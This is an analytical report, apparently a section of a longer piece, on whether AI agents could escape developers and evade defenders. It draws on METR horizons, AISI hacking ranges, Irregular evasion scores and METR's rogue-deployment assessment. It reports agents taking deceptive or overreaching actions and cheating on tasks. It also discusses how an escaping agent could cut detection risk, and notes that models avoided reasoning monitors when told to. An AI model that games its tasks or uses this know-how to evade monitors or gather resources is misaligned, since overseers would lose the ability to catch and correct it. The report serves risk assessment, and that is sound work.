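Even the 0.83% chance holds only if the agent stops as soon as it fails. If it doesn't notice the failure and works through all 40 hours, defenders have all that time to catch it, and the whole campaign's chance of success drops to 0.57%. Agents often behave like this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that in runs decided by a first mistake, 72.6% of agents carried on working or declared the task done.

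An agent trying to escape from the company that built it is close to this second case. All its copies run on the company's servers, so staff who catch one can shut down the rest and search the logs for earlier attempts. But they have to recognise what they have found and be willing to act on it. If they treat the first detection as a glitch and restart the agent, it can try again.

### Actions that allow only one try

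Some actions allow only one try even if nobody is watching. An agent that wipes the wrong disk or sends a threat to the wrong person can't undo the mistake. Benchmark success is a weaker guide to how agents will do at such actions, because agents often succeed on benchmarks after first getting things wrong.

Kwa and colleagues describe a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to fix a small program. It added code in the wrong place, made several failed edits that left indentation errors and duplicated functions, and finally rewrote the whole file. It could learn from each error message, and the failed edits did not count against it once the program worked. If the first edit had been irreversible, the run would have ended there.

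Losing the chance to retry a failed step can greatly reduce the odds that a long plan succeeds. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and an agent gets each one right on the first try 90% of the time. If it can notice a failure and try that step once more with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan about 90% of the time. An agent with the same skill at each step but no second try completes the plan only about 35% of the time.

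Scores that count only the best of several runs exaggerate further. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent runs 67% of the time, but someone has to pick out the successful run and discard the others. Kwa and colleagues note that taking the best of several runs can substantially raise scores on some of their tasks. METR's horizons avoid this flaw because every run counts towards the success rate.

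A plan that needs the same delicate operation to work every time depends on the chance that *all* the runs succeed. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, which found that the task length with a 50% chance of four runs all succeeding was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon.

Agents can still do some of their trial and error in advance. One of METR's scaffolds has the model propose six commands, scores them and runs only the best. This also works when the commands are irreversible, as long as the model can tell which is best without running them. An agent might also rehearse on a copy of the target system, if it can build an accurate one.

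### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

A plan with 20 irreversible steps succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 36% of the time if each is 95% reliable. Someone assessing the plan can't determine from METR's tasks which figure applies.

Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, which makes sense because failures would be so rare. An agent that is 99% reliable would fail about three of the 300. Three failures are compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.2% to 3%, so even this many tasks would give only a rough answer. The tasks must be varied because otherwise, Kwa writes in his January note for METR, the suite could miss the kind of task the agent would fail in actual use. They must also be almost free of errors, and METR has had to repair tasks even in a suite of only 228.

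Horizons at very high reliability are also short. For the agent with a 16-hour horizon, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, and a Weibull curve with *k* at 0.6 implies 50 seconds. METR points out that measuring such horizons would require short tasks, which are harder to design and harder to get dependable human times for.

Researchers also cannot read the 99% horizon off a curve fitted to the middle of the data. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. But Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's, and he calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

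Even the 80% horizon is uncertain. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), an analyst changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve has only two parameters and failures on easy tasks change its whole shape. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) accounts for the wide differences in difficulty between tasks that take people equally long. For one model from late 2025, it gives an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but only five minutes for a task picked at random. METR's estimate was 42 minutes, and one of its statisticians replied that his model gave about twice METR's usual figures for the best models.

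### What the formula leaves out

*D*, which the detection formula treats as a property of the defenders, also depends on what the agent does. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in median detection time from 11 to 14 days largely to intruders who stayed hidden for long periods, often in network edge devices that lack the usual monitoring. Criminal groups tended to seek immediate impact, so a single value of *D* would be inaccurate for both kinds of intruder.

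An agent can also lower its risk of being caught by acting more slowly. Suppose the agent in the illustration spreads the 40-hour plan over 80 hours, and this cuts its hourly risk of detection to a quarter. If it spends the extra 40 hours just waiting, its chance of success rises from 0.55% to 3.1%. But if it spends them on extra work, such as covering its tracks, each added hour brings a new chance of a mistake, and its chance of success stays at 0.55%. Slowing down helps only if it lowers the risk of detection by more than it raises the risk of failure.

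Mistakes and detection are not independent either, since an error can alert staff. The agent's horizon was measured in a sandbox, where it recovered easily from some errors that defenders might react to in a real attempt. Multiplying the two chances may therefore understate the defenders' effect. But if only fatal mistakes attract attention, the formula counts some failures twice and makes the plan look harder than it is.

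Finally, defenders learn from the agent's failed tries. If they halve the detection half-life after each one, the second try has a 0.017% chance of success and later tries have almost none. The agent's total chance of success is then just 0.57%, even if it can keep trying indefinitely after being detected. The agent may also learn from its failures if it keeps a record that the defenders do not find.

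## How far do AI agents get in simulated company networks that nobody is defending?

An agent's chance of success against a security team depends on how skilled it is at breaking into computer networks and how likely the team is to catch it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has published detailed measurements of that skill, all on networks that nobody was defending. Its tests are closer to what a dangerous plan would require than the tasks behind METR's horizons are, because such a plan could easily involve breaking into other people's computers.

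### A time horizon for hacking

AISI calculates a cyber time horizon in much the same way as METR does for software. Its tasks are self-contained puzzles in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The longest would take a human expert 12 hours. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI reports the 80% horizon and allows the model 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

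In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. This revision raised the implied yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. The February estimate rests on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results for the same period.

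Two models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better than either trend predicted. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. AISI's tasks, like METR's, are therefore too short to measure these models' horizons.

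Going from 16 minutes to 12 hours takes about five and a half doublings, or just over two years at 4.7 months per doubling. But Mythos Preview was passing the longest tasks about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out. The comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, since Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at hacking even at the time, and six tasks are too few to establish a 12-hour horizon. AISI wrote in its post that it could not tell whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

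The token limit is another reason to treat these horizons as low estimates. Without it, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon, so AISI keeps the limit and accepts that the results understate what the models can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that larger token budgets produce higher success rates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. At that price, 2.5 million tokens cost roughly $2, and few attackers would give up after spending so little.

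### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Attacking a company takes more than solving hacking puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains why the institute began building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks and defence. A typical hacking puzzle has a handful of Linux machines that can all reach one another and few false leads. In a company network, an intruder has to explore, go back after dead ends and use what it learned in one place somewhere else. Ghanem calls much of this work boring but expects it to reveal a lot about where AI agents get stuck.

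AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps over all ten, which means the seven failures averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

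Cooling Tower, a range that was harder for the models of the time, involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. It got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers, so AISI drew no conclusion about the model's skill with industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version from later in the model's development. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10. These samples are small, and a difference of three or more successes between the two checkpoints on The Last Ones would arise by chance about 37% of the time even if they were equally good at it. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely.

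The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 had. AISI points out that when a model stalls partway, its progress through the steps does not show whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or cannot sustain a long plan. A time horizon is meant to measure the ability to sustain a long plan, so a failed run on a range is hard to compare with a time horizon.

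AISI said these ranges are easier than many real networks because they have no active defenders, no defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

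### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security architecture. The designers worked through how an attacker might approach the network and planned its protections accordingly. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes some of the results:

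- separate domains for corporate systems, management and research;
- a dedicated workstation for administrators with special privileges;
- signed or encrypted traffic inside the network;
- endpoint protection, which is software on each machine that detects and blocks suspicious activity.

AISI also built Zero Energy without a planted route to the goal. In its earlier ranges, the designers had deliberately included a series of weaknesses that led to the goal, so a solution certainly existed. In Zero Energy, the models had to find a way in that the designers did not know about, and there might not have been one. This makes the results harder to interpret than those of a cooperative sandbox task, which is solvable by definition.

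Planted weaknesses can make models look much more capable than they are. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which every model scored near the maximum against a planted flaw. But all nine leading models scored zero against a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of production software.

In Zero Energy, the models were told to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and given no further guidance. They started with a machine connected to the network, but had no login credentials for the company's systems and no internet access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, made by OpenAI, succeeded in every run they completed.

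| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the limit AISI sets when measuring cyber horizons, so those horizons are weak evidence of whether a model can complete a run like this.

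Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model is almost perfectly reliable. If its true success rate were 78%, it would still succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. All twelve runs were also on the same network, and the model might fail every time on a different one.

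AISI set up the Zero Energy range incorrectly, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no credentials, but in effect they started like an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. Zero Energy therefore shows much more about what the models can do once inside than about whether they can break in. AISI's earlier ranges also start with a foothold, so the mistake does not make Zero Energy easier than them in this respect. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test the two starting points separately.

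Other features of the range favoured the models. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features that did not work well inside its simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to navigate but also fewer possible ways in.

### A hardened network and a defended one

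A hardened network is designed to be difficult to attack, while a defended network has people or automated systems that watch for attacks and respond to them. Hardening is like a bank vault's thick walls, which determine how long a burglar needs to break in. Defense is like a guard who responds to the alarm, which limits how long the burglar has.

Zero Energy was hardened, but it was not defended in this sense. Its endpoint protection could block some actions automatically, an advance on the earlier ranges. But there was no person or AI system to investigate what was happening or try to remove the intruder.

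| Condition | The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the goal | Planted | Not planted |
| Hardened design | No | Yes |
| Automated security tools | No | Yes |
| Active defenders | No | No |
| Starting point | Foothold inside | Outside intended, but effectively a foothold |

The usual descriptions can blur this distinction. AISI's posts call its earlier networks "weakly defended" in some places and "undefended" in others, although none of them had defenders. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI says its results support that rating for both Astra models, but a model can meet this definition without facing a security team. Testers may also disagree about what counts as hardened,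 since Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Hardening and defence work best together. The design of Zero Energy delayed GPT-6.2 Astra for a median of 15.4 hours, during which a security team could have noticed the intruder and shut it out. Without a team, the delay only added to the cost of the attack, which was still just $168.

The two Astra models have the same score on Zero Energy, but one took almost three times as long, so they might do very differently against defenders. As a rough estimate from the detection formula, if defenders have a detection half-life of eight clock hours, a 15.4-hour run would escape notice about 26% of the time and a 42.6-hour run only 2.5% of the time. With Mandiant's 14 days as the half-life, the figures would be 97% and 92%. AISI's results do not show which half-life is more realistic for agents like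 these.

The run times might also change if the network were defended. The models had no reason to avoid detection, and a more careful attack could take longer or fail. Their experiments on unfamiliar systems could be a particular weakness, because such experiments usually cause errors that could alert defenders. But a model that can invent new techniques may find some that defenders' tools don't detect. Zero Energy can't settle this, because a run can count as a success whether it is noisy or quiet.

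AISI has long known about this gap. In February 2025, Ghanem said that the ability to evade monitoring was "probably the first thing" to check when evaluating these risks. He also said that realistic ranges are rare because the people who can build them are busy defending real networks. In April 2026, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has endpoint protection but no incident response. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, and says models may soon do too well on passive networks for the results to be informative.

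### What changed between April and December

In April, AISI's best result was 3 successes in 10 attempts on a vulnerable network with a planted route. In December, it reported 12 in 12 on a hardened network with no planted route. This is strong evidence of rapid progress in attacking networks, but it does not establish a rate of progress, because AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is. Some press coverage compared the five months spent building the test with GPT-6.2 Astra's five-hour run. As Thesis9 points out, building a test is a different task from passing it, so the comparison does not show how long human attackers would need.

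GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which suggests that Zero Energy is the much harder range. The Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy, so their advantage over Sol can't come from an easier test.

The difference between Sol and the Astra models may still be smaller than it looks. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A test with a single goal at the end of a long attack can also make a moderate improvement look dramatic. If a model has to get past 30 obstacles and gets past each one 90% of the time, it completes the attack in about 4% of runs. At 99.5%, it completes the attack in 86% of runs.

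The results may also understate what the models can do. AISI calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", and according to Zorz, it thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could each improve them. Anthropic's latest models have not yet attempted Zero Energy, so results on that range do not show which company's models perform best there.

The change since April mainly weakens one reason for doubting that an agent could carry out a plan that someone is trying to stop. In April, it was reasonable to think that a well-designed network might be too difficult for any model even if nobody was watching. After Zero Energy, that is no longer a safe assumption, at least for a small network in which the agent already has a foothold. But the tests did not measure whether the agent could avoid detection, keep its access once defenders responded, or seriously damage a live network.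 Defenders also have stronger AI than they did in April, and AISI notes that they have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released the model with tighter restrictions on higher-risk cyber work and extra vetting for users who want broader access. Such protections are much less effective for models with downloadable weights, because users can often remove the protections and the developer cannot withdraw the model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, with the larger gap on its simulated networks. If that lag holds, a downloadable model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. But AISI warns that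 the lag may change and that open models may not repeat the sudden advances closed models made in April.

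## Does skill at long tasks carry over to active opponents and avoiding detection?

A model that can take over an unmonitored network may still be poor at avoiding detection. Testing this requires giving the same models both kinds of task, as Irregular did in September 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On attacks with many stages, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average and Sol 27%. On shorter network attack tasks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 94%. But on tasks that required avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

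### An evasion score stuck near 50%

In Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, a model must carry out an attack from start to finish, including planning it and recovering when a step fails. The evasion tasks belong to a separate set of 22 short tasks, each with one objective. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the evasion tasks as measuring whether a model can avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools.

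Scores on Irregular's evasion tests have hardly changed across four OpenAI models. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* covers the weakest of them, GPT-5.2-Codex, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives results for GPT-5.5 and an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Multi-stage scenarios | Network attack | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Evasion |
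|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0% | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier test | 28% | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later test | 27% | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 100% | 100% | 52% |

The evasion score started at 51%, so a large improvement should have been visible. The odds of success on the multi-stage scenarios rose almost fourfold between Sol and Astra. The same rise in the odds of evasion would have brought the evasion score to about 80%.

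The tests could easily miss small improvements, though. Sol's evasion score differed by five points between its two tests, as much as the largest difference between neighbouring models in the table. Sol also scored lower on all three groups of short tasks the second time. This could be chance, or Irregular may have changed something about the tests, which would make comparisons between rounds of testing less reliable than the direct comparison of Sol and Astra.

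Astra may also have become much better at some kinds of evasion while failing completely at others, which the average would not show. It solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once, and the two it never solved must both be evasion tasks, since it had perfect scores in the other two groups. Sol had solved all 22 at least once in its earlier test. If every task counts equally, Astra could average 52% with two zeros only if there were at least five evasion tasks. With five, it would have averaged 87% on the other three, and with eight, 69% on the other six. It may have failed the two tasks because it refused to attempt them.

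The tasks also cover only one kind of stealth. Fooling a security product, fooling an investigator, and hiding a plan from someone who reads the model's written reasoning are different skills. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could evade monitoring of its reasoning when instructed to.

Irregular's comparison shows that, on one small set of tasks, a large gain in attacking came without a similar gain in avoiding security tools. This weakness does not extend to every kind of protection. On another Irregular benchmark, which uses real software and hardware with their production defences left on, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Those defences can be hard to break, but nobody adjusts them during the attack.

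Fixed defences can still greatly reduce agents' success. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) tested whether agents that already had access to a machine could keep it after restarts and the loss of their original login. Five agents succeeded on 28–42% of 203 tasks, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. With standard security controls turned on for 128 of the tasks, success on those tasks fell by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%, so every agent lost at least half of its successes. Some of these tasks may have become impossible for anyone with the controls on, in which case part of the drop doesn't reflect a weakness of the agents.

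### What METR concluded about rogue deployments

Irregular's results are consistent with METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which found that agents are significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries than at long software projects. The agents did best on tasks where progress is easy to check, such as optimising code or finding vulnerabilities. METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (including hacking METR's own infrastructure) and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they use agents internally. It also had access to the most capable internal models at all four companies. METR's conclusion is an overall judgement rather than a score, so it doesn't show how fast the weaker skills are improving.

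METR then considered whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

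The evidence about motive is mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The main difference between METR's minimal and robust deployments is the opposition a model must overcome. A model needs ordinary technical skill and a gap in the monitoring to start a few unauthorised agents, but keeping many running means beating people who know something is wrong and can switch off the machines. Skill at long software tasks helps much more with starting a deployment than with keeping it going.

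METR also tested the monitoring directly by having one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic, acting in place of an AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The most capable models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

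This means that a technically skilled human could beat the monitors, and that having to plan in writing partly held the models back. A model that could plan the same attack without writing it down would be more dangerous even if it were no better at evasion. A test like Irregular's, which measures whether security tools notice an agent's actions, might show no change.

METR's conclusions apply to the models that companies had in February and March 2026, well before Astra. At the time, METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It has not since said that they have. When it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October, it agreed that the risk was low, still mainly because of the models' limited capabilities.

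### Agents against agents

Researchers can measure skill against an opponent more directly by testing agents against one. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on 466 matches between agents, points out that most published hacking scores come from tests without an opponent. Agents now often score above 80% on the popular leaderboards, but mostly in tests of this kind.

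Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* that models scored about 70% on questions about security but only 20–40% in early contests where they had to attack and defend at the same time. The gap shows that knowing about attacks isn't enough to do well in these contests. It doesn't show how much an opponent matters, because the two kinds of test are very different.

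In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 15-minute matches between two teams of Claude Sonnet 4 agents. Each team had one agent attacking the other team's machine and another defending its own. The attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3% of cases, while the defenders fixed at least one vulnerability in 54.3%. But many fixes interrupted the services the machine was supposed to provide. Defenders fixed a vulnerability and kept every service running in only 23.9% of cases, and also kept the attacker out in 15.2%. By these stricter standards, the difference between attack and defence was no longer statistically significant.

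The matches were too short to test long plans, and 12 of the 23 ended in draws, often because neither side achieved much. They do show that the measured strength of a defence depends heavily on what the defenders must protect. A company can stop nearly any intruder by unplugging its network, but it can rarely operate without one.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by running the same attacker on the same networks with and without a defending agent. The defender could strengthen the machines, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. Depending on the scenario, the attacker's success ranged from 41% to 100% without the defender and from 0% to 55% with it.

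These ranges do not cover exactly the same scenarios, so the direct comparisons are more informative:

- On two networks, of six and 30 machines, the attacker went from capturing every target to capturing none when the researchers used the most effective defensive arrangement.
- In a military intelligence scenario, it went from controlling all 16 machines to controlling none.
- In a simulated company, it progressed a third as fast and took over 45% fewer machines.

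Under the detection formula, slowing an attack to a third of its speed makes it take three times as long, which cubes its chance of escaping notice, so a 50% chance falls to 12.5%.

But the defenders had big advantages. In one arrangement, a single defending agent had full administrative control of every machine. On the six- and 30-machine networks, the attacker had only an hour, and a defender could finish its initial work to secure the network within 15 minutes. Some of the effect may therefore come from fixing weaknesses before the attacker reached them, rather than from detecting and outwitting it. The lead researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which makes AI security tools.

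An agent's performance can depend heavily on whether it attacks or defends. One of the company's smaller models captured nothing as an attacker on the networks where it was compared directly with Claude Opus 4.6, but it defended those networks as well as Opus did. In the simulated company, it detected the attacker ten times as fast as Opus did, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender. A detection half-life would therefore need to measure the time until an effective response rather than the first alarm.

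### Commercial protection and a real network

A commercial security product is in some ways a more realistic opponent than an experimental agent, but it is hard to use in a controlled test. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran a series of attacks on an eight-machine network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated tool made by their employer, Horizon3.ai, and language models defended the network by choosing Defender's settings. The experiments therefore don't show how well language models can attack a network with this protection.

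The trials show how unstable the opponent can be. The product's response system automatically cuts off users or machines. In two baseline attacks two days apart, with the same settings, it recorded 111 such actions and then 991. In some early trials, it reacted to alerts left over from previous runs and ended the attacks so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no data. The settings the language models chose accounted for less than 2% of the blocks observed.

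If a product's behaviour can vary ninefold in two days, an agent's evasion score may depend on when it was tested. Vendors also update their products, so a constant evasion score over several months could mean that models are improving as fast as the tools they are trying to evade. But if Irregular tested Sol and Astra against identical tools, such updates would not explain why they scored the same.

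An agent that sets off a product's alert may still succeed, because someone may have to pick out that alert and act on it. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study in which security teams received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of these, or roughly two to 13 a day, came from real attacks.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the test with the most realistic network, though its opposition was the least realistic. AI agents and ten professionals looked for vulnerabilities in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in use. The professionals committed to at least ten hours of work, and the Stanford-led team counted only what its own agents found in their first ten hours. The best agent ranked ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It ran on ARTEMIS,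 a scaffold the team had built to direct several agents at once.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have stopped. The researchers watched the agents throughout so that they could end a session if anything went wrong. Participants earned points for the severity and technical complexity of what they found, but not for going unnoticed. The trial is good evidence that agents can cope with the size and disorder of a real network, but its only evidence about stealth is that the staff had suspicious actions to approve.

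The trial measured false reports, a weakness that would matter more against defenders. Two of the 11 vulnerabilities reported by the best agent were not real, nor were five of the 11 reported by ARTEMIS running on GPT-5 alone. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. A false lead took up some of the agent's time in this trial, but on a defended network each attempt to follow one up would give someone another chance to notice the agent.

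The trial also gives a reason to doubt low scores. GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, beating half of the professionals, but scored 19.4 and came last with a simpler scaffold. On a standard set of hacking puzzles, the same two combinations had scored almost equally, at 48.6% and 45.9%, because the puzzles were too short to show the benefit of the better scaffold. Two other scaffolds found nothing in the trial because the models refused the work, although the same models did not refuse it with ARTEMIS. An evasion score of 52% might likewise depend as much on the scaffold as on the model.

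### A separate ability or a delayed one?

These results fit two explanations. Skill against opponents may be a separate ability that improves little as models get better at long tasks, or it may depend on the same general capability but appear later.

Irregular's evasion scores are the best evidence that evading detection is a separate ability from skill at long tasks. From GPT-5.2-Codex to Astra, success on multi-stage scenarios rose from zero to 59%, while evasion rose by three points. Training is a plausible reason for the difference. AI companies train their models heavily on tasks that a program can score, and METR found that agents are strongest where success is easy to check. It is expensive to check whether a skilled security team would have noticed something, and developers have good reasons not to train their models to hide. If this explanation is right, horizons could double several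 more times without agents getting much better at evasion, but evasion could improve suddenly if someone trained a model for it.

The case for a delay rests partly on the multi-stage scenarios. GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of them, which Irregular called "the composition gap", saying the model had strong individual skills but could not reliably combine them. At that point, combining skills could also have looked like a separate ability. Three models later, Astra succeeded at least once on nine of ten scenarios. Evasion draws on many of the same skills, such as tracking what has happened and changing course on partial evidence, so it may improve once these are reliable enough.

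If this account is right, evasion should have started to rise by now unless the delay is long. Supporters can always claim a longer delay, so the account is useful only if they say how long they expect it to be. Evidence can at least contradict METR's prediction that robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months of its spring assessment.

An improvement might also not show up in success rates, because defenders can use the latest models too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defence to improve as much as attack, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because it did not follow successive generations of models on both sides. The smaller model's success as a defender suggests that, in simple networks, a defender's privileged access can matter more than its model's capability.

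### Data that could settle it

A success rate against an opponent mixes two quantities, and researchers need to separate them. A standard way to do this, similar to chess ratings, is to give attacker *i* a skill *a*ᵢ and defender *j* a skill *d*ⱼ, and assume that the chance of the attacker winning is

*p* = σ( *a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ )

where σ is the S-shaped function in METR's horizon curve. An attacker and defender with skills of 1 each win half the time. If a new model raises the attacker's skill to 2, it beats the old defender 73% of the time. If the defender also improves to 2, the attacker's success rate goes back to 50%, and someone who saw only the matches between current models would think that nothing had changed.

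To estimate the skill of both attackers and defenders, researchers would have to keep old defenders unchanged and test every generation of attackers against every generation of defenders. They could then compare each attacker's skill with its task horizon. If adversarial skill lags general capability by some months, it should rise along a similar curve, and models with equal horizons should be about equally skilled against opponents. If it is a separate ability, models with equal horizons could differ widely in adversarial skill, so a longer horizon would be weak evidence of it.

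Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing tests. Researchers would need about 380 independent attempts per model to tell a 51% success rate from a 61% one, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so researchers would also need many different networks and defenders.

They would also need reliable horizons for comparison, which are becoming harder to get. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. One of the two models in Irregular's comparison therefore has no clear horizon to compare with its evasion score.

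Training experiments could give a more direct answer than comparisons between released models. Researchers could train one copy of a model on more long software tasks, leave another unchanged, and test both against the same defenders. If the extra training lengthened the model's time horizon but didn't improve its results against the defenders, that would suggest that dealing with opponents is a separate ability. A second experiment could train a copy on evasion and measure how quickly it improved, which would show how much of the current weakness comes from a lack of practice. Developers may be reluctant to run this second experiment because they would have to make a model that is good at hiding from them.

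## Can an AI agent obtain money, accounts and computing power by itself?

An AI agent that has escaped its developer and avoided detection still needs a computer to run on. The machine it has already reached may be enough for a plan that takes an hour, but a plan that takes months needs computing power that the agent can keep paying for, or keep replacing as the owners take it back. To get that, the agent has to deal with people and companies that have their own interests. A cloud provider can ask for identification, a bank can freeze an account, a supplier can keep a deposit and send nothing, and any of them can call the police.

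### Earning enough to grow

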